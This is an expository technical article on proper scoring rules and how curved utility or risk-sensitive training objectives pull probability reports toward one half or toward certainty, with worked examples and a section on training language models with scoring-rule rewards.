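# How nonlinear utility and risk-sensitive objectives distort reports under proper scoring rules

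## Scoring rules, honest reports and the assumption of linear reward

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened. For example, a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.9, and a client promises to pay her one dollar minus the squared difference between the number she reports and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If she reports 0.9, she gets 99 cents when it rains and 19 cents when it stays dry. If she reports 1, she gets a dollar when it rains and nothing when it stays dry. By her own probabilities, reporting 0.9 earns her 91 cents on average and reporting 1 earns her 90. Reporting 0.8 also earns her 90 cents on average, and no other number earns her more than 0.9 does.

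Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the client paid her, in dollars, the probability she had given to the actual outcome, so that an answer of 0.9 earned 90 cents if it rained and 10 cents if it didn't. If she thought rain 90% likely, that answer would earn her 82 cents on average, while an answer of 1 would earn 90. She would claim certainty, and so would a colleague who thought rain only 60% likely, which would leave the client unable to tell their beliefs apart.

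The *belief*, p, is the probability the forecaster holds or, for a trained model, the true outcome frequency that it could learn. The *report*, q, is the probability she states, which the client scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the belief itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give the forecaster no reason to report her belief. For example, a client who pays her one dollar whatever she reports is using a proper rule.

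### Three rules and their scales

This literature mostly uses three strictly proper rules: the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950; the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952; and the spherical score. With many possible outcomes, the report is a distribution, q₁, q₂ and so on, and i is the outcome that occurs.

| Score | Event happens | Event does not happen | Many outcomes | Range |
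|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $1-q^2$ | $\frac{1}{2}+q_i-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j^2$ | 0 to 1 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | $\ln q_i$ | minus infinity to 0 |
| Spherical | $\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$ | 0 to 1 |

A report of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't under the quadratic rule. The corresponding scores are −0.11 and −2.30 under the logarithmic rule, and 0.99 and 0.11 under the spherical. Of the three, only the logarithmic score has no lower bound. A forecaster who gave probability 0.001 to something that then happens scores −6.9, and one who gave it probability zero scores minus infinity.

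Papers put the quadratic score on different scales, which causes confusion. Gneiting and Raftery's version runs from −2 to 0, and the version in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) runs from −1 to 1. Both ranges are twice as wide as that of the version in the table. Papers on forecasting mostly quote the Brier score, which is a loss, so lower is better. On yes/no questions it is usually the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. This is equivalent to 0.75 on the table's scale.

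### Why the honest report has the highest average

For the quadratic score the proof takes one line. With belief p and report q, the expected score is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-q^2] \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2 .$$

Only the last term on the right contains q. It is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. A dishonest report lowers the expected reward by the squared distance between q and p, which is the cent our forecaster lost by reporting 0.8 or 1.

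The proof assumes, but does not show, that the forecaster maximizes her expected score. This assumption enters with the left-hand side, which multiplies each of the two possible payments by its probability and adds the results. The proof then finds the q that makes this sum largest.

Honest reporting also maximizes the expected score under the other two rules. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only at q = p. For the spherical score, treat the belief and the report as vectors. The expected score is the dot product of the belief with the report scaled to length one, which is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Since the entries of each vector sum to one, the belief and the report must then be equal.

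All three are instances of a general construction due to Leonard Savage, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of it. Leaving aside degenerate cases, every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event comes from a strictly convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected score of someone who believes p and reports it. A forecaster who reports q receives G(q) + (1−q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not. If the forecaster believes p, the expected score is G(q) + (p−q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster does best by reporting p.

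By the same formulas, the gap between the two payments is G′(q), the slope of the curve. For the quadratic score, the slope is 2q − 1. At a report of one half, the gap is zero and the forecaster receives 0.75 whatever happens. At 0.9, the gap is 0.8. A more confident report is therefore a bigger gamble. For a forecaster who believes 0.9, the higher average payment more than compensates for the gamble if she cares only about the average.

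If the forecaster maximizes expected payment, the client can also rescale the payment without changing which report is best. Multiplying every score by a positive stake b and adding a constant c makes the expected payment b times the old one plus c, so the same report still maximizes it. Examples include paying in cents instead of dollars and switching between the various quadratic scales. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that for a risk-averse forecaster, the best report in general changes when the client changes b or c.

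### Utility and attitudes to risk

Economists describe a dislike of risk with a *utility function*, u, which gives the value a person places on an amount of money (or score). The person picks the option with the highest expected utility, and the shape of u reflects her attitude to risk.

For example, a fair coin toss that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails has an average payoff of 0.5. If u is a straight line, she is indifferent between the toss and a certain 0.5, so she is *risk-neutral*. If u is the square root, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as a certain 0.25, and she would trade the toss for any sure payment above that. This curve is concave, meaning it bends downward, and she is *risk-averse*. If u is the square, the curve is convex, the toss is worth as much to her as a certain 0.71, and she is *risk-seeking*.

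Under the quadratic score, the forecaster who believes 0.9 gets an expected utility of 0.939 from reporting honestly and 0.942 from reporting 0.85 if she has square-root utility. With squared utility, she gets 0.886 from reporting honestly and 0.900 from reporting 1. The scoring rule is still proper, but propriety only guarantees that an honest report maximizes her expected score, and she is maximizing expected utility instead.

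### Models trained on scores

Much of the recent interest in scoring rules comes from people who train language models and use scores as rewards rather than as payments to forecasters. In reinforcement learning, the model is treated as a *policy*, which maps each prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs. The training procedure samples outputs, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make better-rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is a strictly proper score and training continues until no further change would raise the average reward, the model ends up reporting what a risk-neutral forecaster would. If training maximizes something other than the average, the model ends up reporting what a forecaster with that objective would. The training objective takes the place of the utility function, so the same mathematics applies without assuming that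 the model wants anything.

The most common reward for models that reason their way to an answer involves no probabilities at all: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and used the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. On the 0-to-1 scale this is correctness plus the quadratic score, minus one.

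The correctness term in such a sum removes the quadratic score's incentive to give wrong answers. The quadratic score alone would fully reward a model for giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q = p. The expected reward with both terms is then p − p(1−p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state an honest confidence in it.

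Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score would not work in place of the quadratic term, because it has no lower bound. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reported at 30% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a certainly wrong answer reported at zero confidence gets 0. Giving correctness a larger weight lowers the probability of being right below which the wrong answer earns more, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

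Their experimental results mostly matched the theorem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The error was 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for one trained on the combined reward, with nearly equal accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on, the error with the combined reward was 0.21, lower than the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still far from honest reporting. Training on a proper score enforces the optimum on questions like the training questions, but doesn't guarantee that honest reporting will carry over to others.

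Forecasting uses the scores more directly, because the probability is the whole answer. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", with the quadratic score as the reward. Training raised the model's score on unseen tournament questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Although the quadratic and logarithmic rewards have the same best policy in theory, they found training more stable with the quadratic one, and suggest this may be because the quadratic score is bounded.

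### How far the "as if" reading holds

That last observation suggests a problem, because if trained models maximized their expected reward, the choice of strictly proper rule would not matter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They also used gpt-oss-120b, training it five times on 7,076 resolved news questions with the same starting point, optimizer and number of steps, and changing only the rule. Besides the three rules above, they used two from the "beta" family, which concentrate the incentive for accuracy in a chosen part of the probability range.

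On 965 held-out questions, calibration error was 0.043 after training on the logarithmic score, 0.054 on the spherical, 0.057 on the quadratic, and 0.095 on the beta rule whose incentives are concentrated around one half, compared with 0.110 for the untrained model. Such a beta rule gives little extra reward for distinguishing 0.95 from 0.99, which may be why its model was still furthest from the common optimum after 200 training steps. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and quadratic runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance were sensitive to the seed. Even so, a calibration error of several hundredths in a trained model is not evidence of a built-in attitude to risk, because unfinished training can produce it under a proper reward.

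All five of these models ended up better calibrated than the one they started from. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) claims that training on proper scores makes calibration worse in practice, which therefore cannot be true in general.

Other departures come from the training recipe. Many recipes add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the best policy is a compromise between scoring well and staying close to that model. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out for this reason. They used a variant of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, but dropped its usual division by the spread of rewards, which can also change which report is optimal. Engineers often put a floor under the logarithmic score as well, to keep it from reaching minus infinity. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a floor at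 probability 0.001 strictly speaking breaks properness, because a forecaster who thinks an event less likely than that does better by reporting zero. This shifts the report by less than 0.001, which will rarely matter.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two errors a model can make when it searches for its own evidence. It may miss available evidence, or it may misstate the probability supported by the evidence it found. Properness concerns the second error, once the evidence is fixed. If the model reports 0.7 when the full record would have justified 0.9, the reward may have pulled the report toward 0.5, or the model may have missed an article.

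## Why a curved utility function changes the best report

A reward can pull a report toward one half even when the forecaster has overlooked nothing. Suppose our forecaster is paid by the quadratic score and her utility is the square root of her payment. An honest report of 0.9 earns her 99 cents if it rains and 19 cents if it stays dry. One more cent is worth about 2.3 times as much to her when she has 19 cents as when she has 99. She would therefore accept a little less money if it rains in exchange for a little more if it stays dry, and she can make that trade by lowering her report.

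The expected score is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the honest report barely lowers the forecaster's average payment, while the gain from evening out her payments is proportional to the step. Any curvature in her utility, however slight, therefore changes her best report.

### The marginal-utility condition

Economists call the slope of the utility function, u′, *marginal utility*. It is the value to the forecaster of one more unit of score at a given score, and it falls as the score rises if the forecaster is risk-averse.

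Suppose the forecaster gives outcome i probability pᵢ, and a report q pays her sᵢ(q) if i occurs. A small change in her report changes each score by a small amount dsᵢ, and so changes her expected utility by

$$\sum_i p_i\,u'(s_i(q))\,ds_i .$$

At her best report this sum is zero for every small change she could make. Now take a risk-neutral forecaster with some other belief, π. The same change of report would alter his expected score by the sum of πᵢdsᵢ. If each πᵢ is proportional to pᵢu′(sᵢ(q)), the two sums are proportional, so they are zero at the same place and q is his best report too. But the rule is strictly proper, so his best report is π. Hence q equals π:

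$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,u'(s_i(q))}{\sum_j p_j\,u'(s_j(q))}.$$

The forecaster's best report for each outcome is her belief multiplied by her marginal utility at the score she would get if that outcome occurred, rescaled so that the reports sum to one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove this for concave utility, under regularity conditions that the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores all meet. Those conditions ensure that a risk-neutral forecaster's expected score has zero slope only at his best report. For a yes/no event, that slope is (π−q)G″(q), so when G″ is positive it is zero only if he reports honestly.

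The weighted belief on the right-hand side is the forecaster's *effective probability*, the belief that would lead a risk-neutral forecaster to give the same report. A client who sees only the report cannot tell which of the two forecasters made it.

For the forecaster with square-root utility and a belief of 0.9, the condition gives a report of 0.834. That report pays her 0.972 if it rains and 0.304 if it doesn't, and her marginal utilities at those payments are 0.507 and 0.906. Multiplying them by her beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.456 and 0.091, which become 0.834 and 0.166 when rescaled to sum to 1.

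Finding that number took trial and error because q appears on both sides of the equation. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, derives the same condition and calls the factor that multiplies each belief a "hedge ratio". Here the ratios are 0.93 for rain and 1.66 for no rain. Bickel doubts that people could reliably do this calculation without a computer. The condition therefore describes an ideal maximizer, and we would need data to know how closely people's reports follow it.

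*Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, treats the report as a price. A scoring rule offers a menu of payment pairs, one for each report. Raising a report of q slightly adds (1−q) units of payment if it rains for every q units it removes if it stays dry, which are fair odds for someone who believes q. The forecaster adjusts her report until those odds match the odds at which she is just willing to trade money in one state for money in the other. The odds she will accept depend on how likely she thinks each state is and on how much she values extra money in it.

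Their theorem covers much more than expected utility. A continuous strictly proper rule has exactly one best report for any forecaster whose preferences are continuous, increasing and *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture of two payment pairs is never worse than the worse of the two. This holds even if she has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, if she thinks the chance of rain lies anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and judges each report by its lowest expected score over that range, she reports 0.6 under the quadratic score.

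A person's utility function may not fully explain her reports, either. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, considers people who have curved utility and also weight probabilities nonlinearly, and finds that they misreport even when the scoring rule is fitted to their utility function.

A curved utility function does not always distort the report. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that a forecaster with logarithmic utility would report honestly even if the client paid her, in dollars, the probability she gave to the actual outcome, because the utility of that payment is the logarithmic score. The scoring rule has to be proper when its payments are measured in utility.

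### Two outcomes: the direction of the shift

For a yes/no event, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability between one half and her belief. They assume that her utility is strictly increasing, strictly concave and twice differentiable, and that the score is strictly proper, continuously differentiable and bounded above. The score must also be symmetric, meaning that a report of q scores the same when the event happens as a report of 1−q does when it doesn't.

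Write s(q) for the payment if the event happens and s(1−q) for the payment if it does not. The condition, in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{u'(s(1-q))}{u'(s(q))}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the belief p is above one half, the left side is greater than 1. The right side equals 1 at q = ½, where the two payments are equal, and it increases with q. This is because raising q raises s(q) and lowers s(1−q), which increases the first factor since marginal utility falls with the score. The odds q/(1−q) also rise, without limit. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one report, which is above one half. At that report the first factor is greater than 1, so q/(1−q) must be smaller than p/(1−p), which means q is below p. Expected utility rises up to this report and falls after it, so the solution is a maximum. By symmetry, a belief below one half leads to a report between that belief and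 one half.

In the running example, the belief has odds of 9. Marginal utility is 1.79 times as high when it stays dry as when it rains, so the report has odds of 9/1.79, or about 5.03.

The second half of the theorem compares forecasters by their *coefficient of absolute risk aversion*, −u″/u′, the usual measure of local risk aversion. If one forecaster's coefficient is higher than another's at every score, her utility function is an increasing, concave transformation of the other's. This multiplies the right side of the condition by a further factor, which exceeds 1 whenever q is above one half. At the less risk-averse forecaster's report, the right side is therefore too large for the more risk-averse forecaster, who must report closer to one half to restore equality. A forecaster who believes 0.9 reports 0.834 with square-root utility but 0.784 with logarithmic utility, whose coefficient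 is twice as large at every score.

This ranking holds only if one person's coefficient of risk aversion is higher at every score. If one person is more risk-averse at low scores and the other at high scores, who shades more can depend on their beliefs. Confident reports expose the forecaster to low scores, so a utility function that bends sharply at low scores and is nearly straight elsewhere distorts confident reports most.

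The symmetry assumption is there because one half has no special attraction of its own. Risk aversion draws the forecaster toward whichever report would pay her the same in both cases, and under a symmetric rule that report is one half. Chambers and colleagues give a form of the problem for exponential utility that makes this visible. The best report is the one that minimizes

$$G(q)+\frac{1}{a}\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

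where G is again the curve of honest expected scores, and a is the risk coefficient. The second term, the *relative entropy* between report and belief, is zero when she is honest and grows as the report moves away. The first term is smallest where the curve G is flat, which for a yes/no event is where the two payments are equal. A small a makes the second term dominate and keeps the report near the belief.

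The forecaster's other income can shift this safe report without the client's knowledge. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that utility can affect elicited probabilities through such outside stakes as well as through the forecast payments. For example, an umbrella seller thinks the chance of rain is one half and will earn an extra 50 cents if it rains. With square-root utility and the quadratic score, she reports about 0.45. A report below one half pays her more in dry weather, when she is otherwise poorer, so she uses the forecast as insurance. If she had believed the chance was 0.45, she would have reported a lower number, further from one half, even though she is risk-averse.

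### More than two outcomes

With more outcomes, the natural guess is that every entry moves toward the uniform distribution. What Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove is weaker. If the forecaster thinks outcome i more likely than outcome j, then

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}>\frac{q_i}{q_j}>1 .$$

A risk-averse forecaster's report keeps the outcomes in the right order but moves the ratios between their probabilities closer to 1. Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, an outcome with a higher reported probability also has a higher score. To see this, swap two unequal entries of a risk-neutral forecaster's honest report. Her expected score falls by (qᵢ−qⱼ)(sᵢ−sⱼ), which must be positive because the rule is strictly proper, so the two differences have the same sign. The outcome with the higher report therefore has the lower marginal utility for the risk-averse forecaster, and dividing the condition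 for i by the condition for j gives the result.

Their example of an entry that moves the other way uses beliefs of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, the logarithmic score, and exponential utility with a = 1. Marginal utility at a score of ln qᵢ is then 1/qᵢ, so the condition makes each qᵢ proportional to pᵢ/qᵢ, and therefore to the square root of pᵢ.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
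| Belief | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| Report | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.511 |

The first entry rises from below one third to above it, yet every ratio between the probabilities shrinks. She believes the first outcome is six times as likely as the second but reports it as 2.4 times as likely. The third outcome's probability falls by 0.139, and part of that goes to the first outcome because it also has a lower score than the third.

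The condition does determine which way the largest and smallest entries move. The largest entry has the lowest marginal utility, so its hedge ratio is below 1 and the entry falls, though never below the uniform level. The smallest entry rises unless it is zero. Only entries in between can move away from the uniform level.

### Bad decisions and merged outcomes

A client who takes such reports at face value may act too cautiously. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that he can also prefer an option that is worse by anyone's standards. One lottery *first-order stochastically dominates* another if, for every amount of money, it offers at least as good a chance of paying that much or more, and for some amount a better chance. Everyone who prefers more money to less should choose the dominant lottery.

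Their construction uses three outcomes, and the following example fits it. A project can succeed greatly, succeed modestly or fail, and it pays the client the same amount after either kind of success. The forecaster has exponential utility with a = 1 and is paid by the logarithmic score. If she thinks the three outcomes are equally likely, she reports honestly, and her report gives the client a 67% chance of being paid. If she instead thinks their probabilities are 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30, she believes the client has a 70% chance of being paid, but she reports 0.56, 0.07 and 0.37, which gives him a 63% chance. A client who uses her reports to choose between two such projects therefore picks the first, which she thinks is less likely to pay.

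This can happen because curved utility distorts reports of lopsided beliefs but not of uniform ones. With only two outcomes, a given forecaster's report always rises with her belief, so the client would rank her projects correctly. Comparisons between forecasters can still be wrong. A forecaster with logarithmic utility who believes 0.9 reports 0.784 under the quadratic score, and looks less optimistic than a risk-neutral colleague who believes and reports 0.8.

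How the client divides up the possibilities matters as well. A risk-neutral forecaster's report for "either A or B" equals the sum of her separate reports for A and B, but a risk-averse forecaster's generally does not. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give two cases that pull in opposite directions:

- A forecaster thinks three outcomes equally likely. Asked about all three, she is honest. Asked only whether the first will occur, she has a belief of one third and shades it upward.
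- A forecaster believes ½, ¼ and ¼. Asked about all three outcomes, she distorts. Asked only whether the first will occur, she honestly reports one half.

With the logarithmic score and a = 1, the distorted report for the first outcome is 0.414 in both cases. The same person can therefore report 0.414 with a belief of either one third or one half, depending on how the client phrased the question. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller conclude that, without further assumptions, neither finer nor coarser questions are systematically better.

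Under further assumptions, dividing a question into finer outcomes can reduce the distortion. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012), in *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, studied reports over continuous quantities under a popular scoring rule. They found that if a forecaster maximizes subjective expected utility and has an empirically plausible level of risk aversion, the reports preserve most important features of the belief without correction. The marginal-utility condition suggests why this could happen with the quadratic score. On the scale used here, the scores for two outcomes differ by the difference between their reported probabilities. When many outcomes share the probability, these differences are all small, so marginal utility is nearly the same everywhere. The difference between two logarithmic scores depends instead on the ratio of the reported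 probabilities, so splitting the outcomes more finely need not bring the scores closer together.

### Risk-seeking forecasters

In *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970), Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy described how risk-averse forecasters hedge toward the uniform report and risk-seeking ones move toward 0 or 1. As Bickel recounts, they worked with the quadratic score, two outcomes, and quadratic and exponential utility functions. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller later extended the risk-averse result to general concave utility and a broad class of scoring rules.

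Sharpening comes from the same condition. For a risk-seeking forecaster, marginal utility rises with the score, so for any report above one half the ratio u′(s(1−q))/u′(s(q)) is below 1. A report above one half that satisfies the condition must then be higher than the belief. With squared utility and the quadratic score, the condition simplifies to

$$q=3p-1 .$$

A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.5 reports it honestly, but one who believes it is 0.6 reports 0.8, and one who believes it is two thirds reports 1. For beliefs above two thirds, the formula gives values above 1, so the forecaster still reports 1. The client therefore gets the same report of certainty from a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely as from one who is sure of it.

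Stronger convexity can turn the solution from a maximum of expected utility into a minimum. With concave utility, both factors on the right side of the odds equation rise with q, so expected utility rises until q reaches the solution and then falls. With convex utility, the odds still rise with q, but the marginal-utility factor falls. If that factor falls faster than the odds rise, expected utility falls until q reaches the solution and rises afterwards.

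This happens with cubed utility under the quadratic score. If the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.6, only a report of 0.258 satisfies the condition, and it gives her the lowest expected utility of any report.

| Report (belief 0.6, cubed utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.258 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.600 |

Every solution of the condition is a minimum for this utility function, so the best report is always at one end of the range. The forecaster reports 0 if her belief is below one half and 1 if it is above, and the two reports are tied at one half. The uniqueness theorem of Chambers and colleagues does not rule this out because it requires quasiconcave preferences. A forecaster with convex utility may prefer either of two extreme payment pairs to their average, which violates that requirement.

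Bickel gives a second-order test that guarantees a maximum if the upward curvature of utility is small enough relative to the downward curvature of the score. In the sentence accompanying the inequality, he reverses this condition and requires the forecaster to be "sufficiently risk preferring", but risk-seeking must be mild to pass the test. For reports near one half, squared utility passes and cubed utility fails.

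These cases also differ in how much a client can infer about the forecaster's belief from her report. Under the conditions of the two-outcome theorem, a risk-averse forecaster gives a different report for every belief, so a client who knew her utility function could work out her belief. If the forecaster with cubed utility reported 1, a client who knew her utility function could infer only that she thinks the event is at least as likely as not.

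## How far reports move under the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores

The marginal-utility condition gives the direction of the shift for any concave utility function, but the size depends on the particular function. Most calculations assume exponential utility, u(s) = −exp(−as), where s is the score and a is the risk coefficient. Absolute risk aversion equals a at every score, so a single number describes the forecaster's attitude to risk. Bickel cites Kirkwood (2004) for the claim that this function approximates a decision maker's true utility well under a variety of conditions.

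A forecaster with a = 0.1 would trade the fair coin toss between scores of 1 and 0 for a guaranteed score of 0.49, and one with a = 1 would trade it for a guaranteed 0.38.

### The log-odds equation

Under exponential utility, marginal utility is proportional to exp(−as). The ratio of marginal utilities in the odds condition therefore depends only on the *score gap*, D(q), which is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

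$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+a\,D(q).$$

The logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, is zero at a probability of one half, 2.20 at 0.9 and −2.20 at 0.1. The equation says that the log-odds of the report fall short of the log-odds of the belief by a times the score gap. Each rule has its own gap:

| Rule | Score gap D(q) | At q = 0.6 | At q = 0.9 | At q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $2q-1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
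| Spherical | $\frac{2q-1}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gap, so under exponential utility it doesn't change the report either. Multiplying every score by a stake b multiplies the gap by b, which has the same effect on the report as multiplying a by b.

For the logarithmic score, the gap is the log-odds of the report, so the equation can be solved exactly, and the report's log-odds equal the belief's log-odds divided by 1 + a. For the quadratic and spherical scores, finding the report that corresponds to a given belief requires a numerical search, though the belief behind a given report can be found by substitution.

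The same equation holds for other utility functions if a × D(q) is replaced by the integral of the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, from the lower score to the higher. Square-root utility has a coefficient of 1/(2s) at score s, so a forecaster with that utility is much more averse to a gamble between low scores than to an equally wide gamble between high ones, whereas exponential utility would make her equally averse to both. When she has square-root utility, believes 0.9 and reports 0.834, the integral is 0.58, the difference between the log-odds of those two numbers.

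### When risk aversion is slight

If a is small, the report is close to the belief, and a straight-line approximation gives the shift. A small change in a probability p changes its log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. The log-odds have to fall by about a × D(p), so the probability falls by about

$$p-q\;\approx\;a\,p(1-p)\,D(p).$$

The shift is zero at certainty, where the factor p(1−p) is zero, and at one half, where the gap is zero. The largest shift is 0.096a for the quadratic score, at a belief of about 0.79; 0.119a for the spherical score, near 0.76; and 0.224a for the logarithmic score, near 0.82. Beliefs below one half shift upward by the same amounts.

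At a belief of 0.9 and a = 0.1, the formula gives a shift of 0.0072 for the quadratic score and 0.0198 for the logarithmic score, close to the exact values of 0.0073 and 0.0195. The approximation is worse at a = 1. It is still close for the quadratic score (0.072 against an exact 0.075) but overstates the logarithmic shift (0.198 against an exact 0.150).

Multiplied by a, the peak values also limit the error for every a, however large. As a rises from zero, the belief p that leads to a fixed report q above one half rises at a rate of p(1−p)D(q) per unit of a, by the log-odds equation. Since p is above q and the gap D grows with the report, this rate is at most p(1−p)D(p), which never exceeds the peak. So under the quadratic score, no exponential forecaster's report is more than 0.096a from her belief, and a client who could bound a could also bound the error. Chambers and colleagues prove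 a related result for a wider class of preferences by constructing a scoring rule that limits misreports uniformly whenever risk aversion has an upper bound.

A small shift in probability can still be a large change in the odds. Suppose a forecaster with a = 1 believes a dam has a 0.001 probability of failing. She reports 0.0027 under the quadratic score and 0.031 under the logarithmic score. Near certainty the quadratic and spherical gaps approach 1, so these rules can multiply the odds of the unlikely outcome by at most e^a, or 2.7 here. The logarithmic gap is unbounded, so the multiplier is too. For a client deciding whether to evacuate a valley, the ratio of the forecaster's report to her belief probably matters more than the difference between them.

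### One belief under three rules

On the scales used so far, a forecaster who believes 0.9 and has a = 1 reports about 0.825 under the quadratic score, 0.810 under the spherical and 0.750 under the logarithmic. The quadratic figure can be checked by adding the gap of 0.65 to 1.55, the log-odds of 0.825, which gives 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9.

The scores in this comparison have different stakes, which helps explain why the logarithmic score seems to distort her report twice as much as the quadratic. A report of one half scores 0.25 less than a correct report of certainty under the quadratic rule, 0.29 less under the spherical and 0.69 less under the logarithmic. Moving from one half to correct certainty therefore raises the score 2.8 times as much under the logarithmic rule as under the quadratic, and a risk-averse forecaster reacts to the larger stake.

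Suppose the client rescales each rule so that a correct report of certainty earns 1 and a report of one half earns 0. To do this, he multiplies the raw scores by the factors in the table below (and adds a constant, which makes no difference here).

| Rule | Factor | Gap at q = 0.7, raw | Gap at q = 0.7, rescaled | Report, raw | Report, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.825 | 0.680 |
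| Spherical | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.79 | 0.810 | 0.665 |
| Logarithmic | 1.44 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 0.750 | 0.711 |

After rescaling, the logarithmic score distorts reports least. Its gap at 0.7 is the widest on the raw scales but becomes the narrowest because its rescaling factor is much smaller than the other two. As the report approaches 1, the logarithmic gap grows without limit, while the rescaled quadratic gap rises only to 4 and the rescaled spherical gap to 3.41. But this forecaster's reports stay well below the range where that matters.

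Rescaling lowers all three reports because every factor is above 1. For this forecaster, the size of the payments matters much more than the choice of scoring rule. Rescaling moves the quadratic report by 0.145, whereas changing the rule on the common scale moves the report by at most 0.046.

### Bickel's comparison

Bickel uses this rescaling to compare the three rules for any number of outcomes. He fixes the scores for a correct report of certainty and for a uniform report, and shows that the rules' relative performance doesn't depend on which two values the client picks. He finds it difficult to justify comparing rules that reward perfect knowledge or ignorance differently.

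He measures risk attitudes by *risk tolerance*, which is 1/a. With a difference of 1 between the scores for certainty and ignorance, he considers risk tolerances of 1 and 10. For two outcomes, solving the log-odds equation at every belief gives these largest shifts:

| Rule | Largest shift, a = 1 | Largest shift, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.19 | 0.030 |
| Quadratic | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| Spherical | 0.24 | 0.038 |

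Bickel summarizes them as about 0.20 and less than 0.04. With more outcomes, a forecaster lowers her report for a given outcome most when she considers all the others equally likely, and he uses that worst case throughout. The worst-case shift for two, four, six and eight outcomes is smallest under the logarithmic score and largest under the spherical score over a wide range of risk tolerances. Adding outcomes does not consistently increase or decrease the shift. Going from two outcomes to four increases it at a risk tolerance of 1 and decreases it at 10, because the forecaster has to spread her remaining probability more thinly but the rescaling factor falls.

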